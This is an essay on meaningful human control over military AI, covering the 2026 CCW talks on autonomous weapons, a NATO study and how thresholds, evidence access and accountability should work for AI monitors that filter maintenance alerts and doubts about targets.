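States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) held 30 days of formal meetings on a text about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for states not to acquire autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for a minimum number for training and countermeasures.

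The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report requires control and human judgment to ensure that these weapons comply with the law of armed conflict, and that people must be able to understand the weapons' use and likely effects in different circumstances.

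States agreed on those words partly because they read them differently. At the same meeting, Russia said each state should choose its own forms of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the wording sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control of a weapon.

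The review conference ended on 21 November. Nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026), but Russia blocked formal negotiations (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). The United States was also reluctant to accept a binding agreement (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Instead, the 128 participating states will spend two years drafting an "international instrument", but they have not agreed that it will be a treaty. A new binding rule from these talks is therefore unlikely before 2028, and a rule about weapons might still not cover the software that selects what their operators see.

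### NATO's study

*Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), which NATO's Science and Technology Organization released in January 2026, examines what control involves beyond the moment of firing. It sorts control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), by who exercises it (one person or several) and by whether it is direct or indirect. An operator who orders a drone home has immediate, individual and direct control. Control is prior, distributed and indirect when, for example, an engineer and a commander agree on the threshold that an AI monitor will use months later.

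According to Nordic Defence Sector's summary, the research group treats meaningful human control as something that people, machines and organisations produce together by acting at each phase of a system's life. The group identifies 17 possible methods, including design guidelines, measures of situation awareness and training for whole organisations. To show how the methods relate, it uses a "holistic bowtie model", which connects the individual operator with the system, the organisation and society. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) had set out such a model in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*.

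The group recommends that designers work with users and other affected people from the start, and says that no solution suits every system. It hopes its methods will lead to research on practical solutions. So the model is most useful for finding gaps. For example, a navy might discover that it had trained its operators to use a monitor but assigned nobody to check the monitor's threshold. The navy couldn't use the model to determine how many hidden events are too many.

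### Three places to put control

Some campaigners and states hold that a person must be able to check each use of force. Their best argument is that the facts can change after planning ends. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular group of tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, and only someone looking at the new situation can say whether the reasons for that attack still justify hunting for single tanks in the area. A check also lets investigators identify the person who judged that particular target.

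The main difficulty is that such checks can easily become a formality. Officers checked each target in Gaza by confirming that it was a man. Supporters can reply that this was never meaningful control, and that an army without time for proper checks should carry out fewer strikes. This answer is consistent but hard to apply to missile defence, where waiting for a person could mean losing the ship.

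Others would place human control mainly in design, rules and limits set beforehand. People think better when they have time, and a commander who chooses the area, the hours and the permitted targets may shape what happens more than an operator with one minute to decide. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023), a position paper, applies this view to design, arguing that the AI system needs an objective that matches the mission's and enough knowledge of the world to reason about the effects of its actions.

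The effect of limits on area and time is easy to estimate. If civilian vehicles that resemble the target enter at a rate of $\lambda$ per square kilometre per hour, and the weapon searches an area $A$ for a time $T$, the chance that at least one enters is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda A T}$$

Suppose one such vehicle enters each ten-square-kilometre area every hour. A weapon that searches four square kilometres for three hours has a 70% chance of meeting one. If the commander limits the search to one square kilometre for half an hour, the chance falls to 5%, even if nobody watches the weapon.

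But the commander has to know $\lambda$, and a column of refugees can multiply it in an afternoon. Limits cover only what planners foresaw, and they work only if people keep to them. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's report that found the Pentagon's AI projects don't always closely follow its own guidelines. Those guidelines differ from limits on a weapon in battle, but if programme offices don't follow them closely in peacetime, it is risky to make rules the main safeguard in war.

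The NATO group takes a third view, that control is spread over a system's whole life and the operator provides one part of it. The Tornado shootdown and the failure at Minab support this view, because much of what went wrong in each case happened well before the final decision. Better supervision at that moment would have addressed only part of either problem.

When many people share control, though, each can blame somebody else. A developer can say that the testers approved the software, the testers can say that the unit changed its settings, and the unit can say that it followed doctrine. An organisation could adopt all 17 of NATO's methods and still have nobody with the authority to stop a strike. The tracing condition helps because it requires a particular person who understands the system and expects to answer for it. The life-cycle view seems the best account of where things go wrong,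 but it amounts to control only if a named person is responsible for each decision.

### Maintenance alerts and doubts about targets

The three views lead to different rules for two hypothetical AI monitors. One sorts maintenance alerts from a fleet of drones and shows mechanics the ones that look serious. The other compares planned targets with new images and other evidence, and selects which doubts about those targets to show a commander.

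| View | Maintenance monitor | Target monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A person can check each use of force | Acceptable unless a fault could affect a decision to fire | May rank doubts but not hide any that bear on a strike |
| Control lies in limits set beforehand | Acceptable with a tested threshold | Acceptable with a tested threshold that nobody loosens during operations |
| Control is spread over the system's life | Acceptable if someone compares hidden alerts with later breakdowns | Acceptable if named people own the threshold, the tests and the audits, and the commander can open the evidence |

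The maintenance monitor is the easier case because its mistakes tend to be discovered. A fault it filters out often leads to a breakdown, and mechanics can then look up the alert and lower the threshold. If a monitor filters out a correct doubt about a target, the commander may never find out, because the building has been destroyed and the enemy controls the area.

Even so, the label "maintenance" is a poor guide to which alerts a monitor can safely hide. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. An alert about such a failure would normally go to maintenance staff, but the failure endangers the crew if the aircraft flies towards a friendly missile battery. Commanders should therefore sort alerts by what could happen if nobody sees them, not by which department normally handles them.

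### Who sets the threshold?

For most maintenance alerts, engineers can set and justify the threshold using data they already have and the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile. If a check takes 15 minutes and always finds the fault, and a missed fault leads to 50 hours of repairs, the threshold should be 0.25/50, or 0.5%.

Running the same calculation backwards shows what a threshold for target doubts implies. Suppose a contractor's default setting hides any doubt with less than a 2% chance of being right, and checking one would take ten minutes. Hiding doubts just below that line makes sense only if a wrong strike does less harm than losing

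$$\frac{10\ \text{minutes}}{0.02} = 500\ \text{minutes}$$

of a reviewer's time, or a little over eight hours. Nobody would defend that trade for a school. If other waiting checks make a reviewer's minutes worth much more, someone should say so and decide which checks come first. The commander who authorises strikes is the right person to approve this number, with legal advice, because it sets a price on the people who might die. An engineer can advise on how many doubts each setting would hide.

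Small doubts also add up. If 300 of 1,000 targets each have a hidden 1% chance of being civilian, about three of them probably are. If the errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one is. A commander who reviews the targets one at a time sees nothing wrong with any of them. An extra line on the screen could at least show the total risk by giving the number of doubts the monitor hid and how many of those targets are expected to be civilian. It would take seconds to read, though the estimate would be only as good as the monitor's probabilities.

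A threshold that rises automatically when the crew is busy, as in the submarine design, also makes tracing harder. A commander may have agreed to that rule months earlier but could hardly have foreseen every situation where it would apply.

Units may have to work out such rules for themselves. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, offers draft unit-level procedures for AI targeting because formal doctrine hasn't yet supplied them. Such a procedure could name the officer who approves the threshold and require a dated record of each change and the reason for it.

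### Who answers for what the monitor hid?

*Box V* (2026), a statement to the UN experts by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, welcomed draft wording under which nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Few governments would disagree with that principle, but it doesn't specify which person remains responsible. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that with a sufficiently autonomous weapon, there might be no one it would be fair to blame. When AI does the monitoring, the greater danger may be that people blame the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

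It would be unfair to blame an operator for a doubt the monitor never displayed, unless the operator had reason and time to look for it. The person who approved the monitor's threshold should answer for the kinds of event it was likely to hide. If the monitor missed far more than its tests had indicated, more of the responsibility falls on the developers and testers, and on whoever fielded it without adequate tests. This division of responsibility works only if the unit records what the monitor hid, which version was running and who had approved its settings.

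If monitoring software learned its own way of scoring doubts, it may filter out a kind of evidence that nobody thought to test, such as sports markings on a playground. Whoever chose to deploy the software is still at fault for accepting an unknown risk, but that is harder to prove than ignoring a warning.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 law-of-war treaty, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If there is doubt about whether a school is being used for military purposes, they must presume that it isn't. The United States never ratified the treaty, but since 2023 the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. It is debatable whether that includes information that an AI monitor recorded but didn't show the commander.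 A commander could say that it never reached them. A critic could answer that it was on the military's own computers and that the military chose the filter. If the commander's argument prevailed, an army could reduce its legal exposure by raising the monitor's threshold for reporting doubts, which would give it an incentive to keep commanders less informed.

### Can the commander see the evidence in time?

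Access to a log gives a commander control only if they can use it before the weapon arrives. The time to open the evidence, judge it and stop the strike must fit into the time left:

$$T_{\text{open}} + T_{\text{judge}} + T_{\text{stop}} \le T_{\text{left}}$$

Suppose the monitor reports a doubt to the commander, who needs two minutes to open the images, five to compare them and one to call off the aircraft. Those eight minutes are acceptable for a target that planners chose the day before, but too long for a missile launcher that will drive away in six. If the commander can't open the database that holds the images, even a day may not be enough.

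The evidence also has to be the original material, such as a picture of the new wall, so that commanders can judge it for themselves. If they see only a summary, such as "possible civilian use, low confidence," they have to trust the monitor a second time. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials made their own judgment by going back to the underlying intelligence.

Someone also has to decide beforehand what happens if nobody resolves a doubt in time. A drone with a minor fault can usually finish its flight. For a planned strike on a building, holding fire fits the presumption in favour of civilians and usually does little harm, because the building will still be there later. Holding fire against a launcher that is about to attack a city could lead to many deaths. An enemy who learned that doubts stop strikes could paint a playground beside every launcher, so a commander who makes holding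 fire the default needs people free to examine those doubts quickly.
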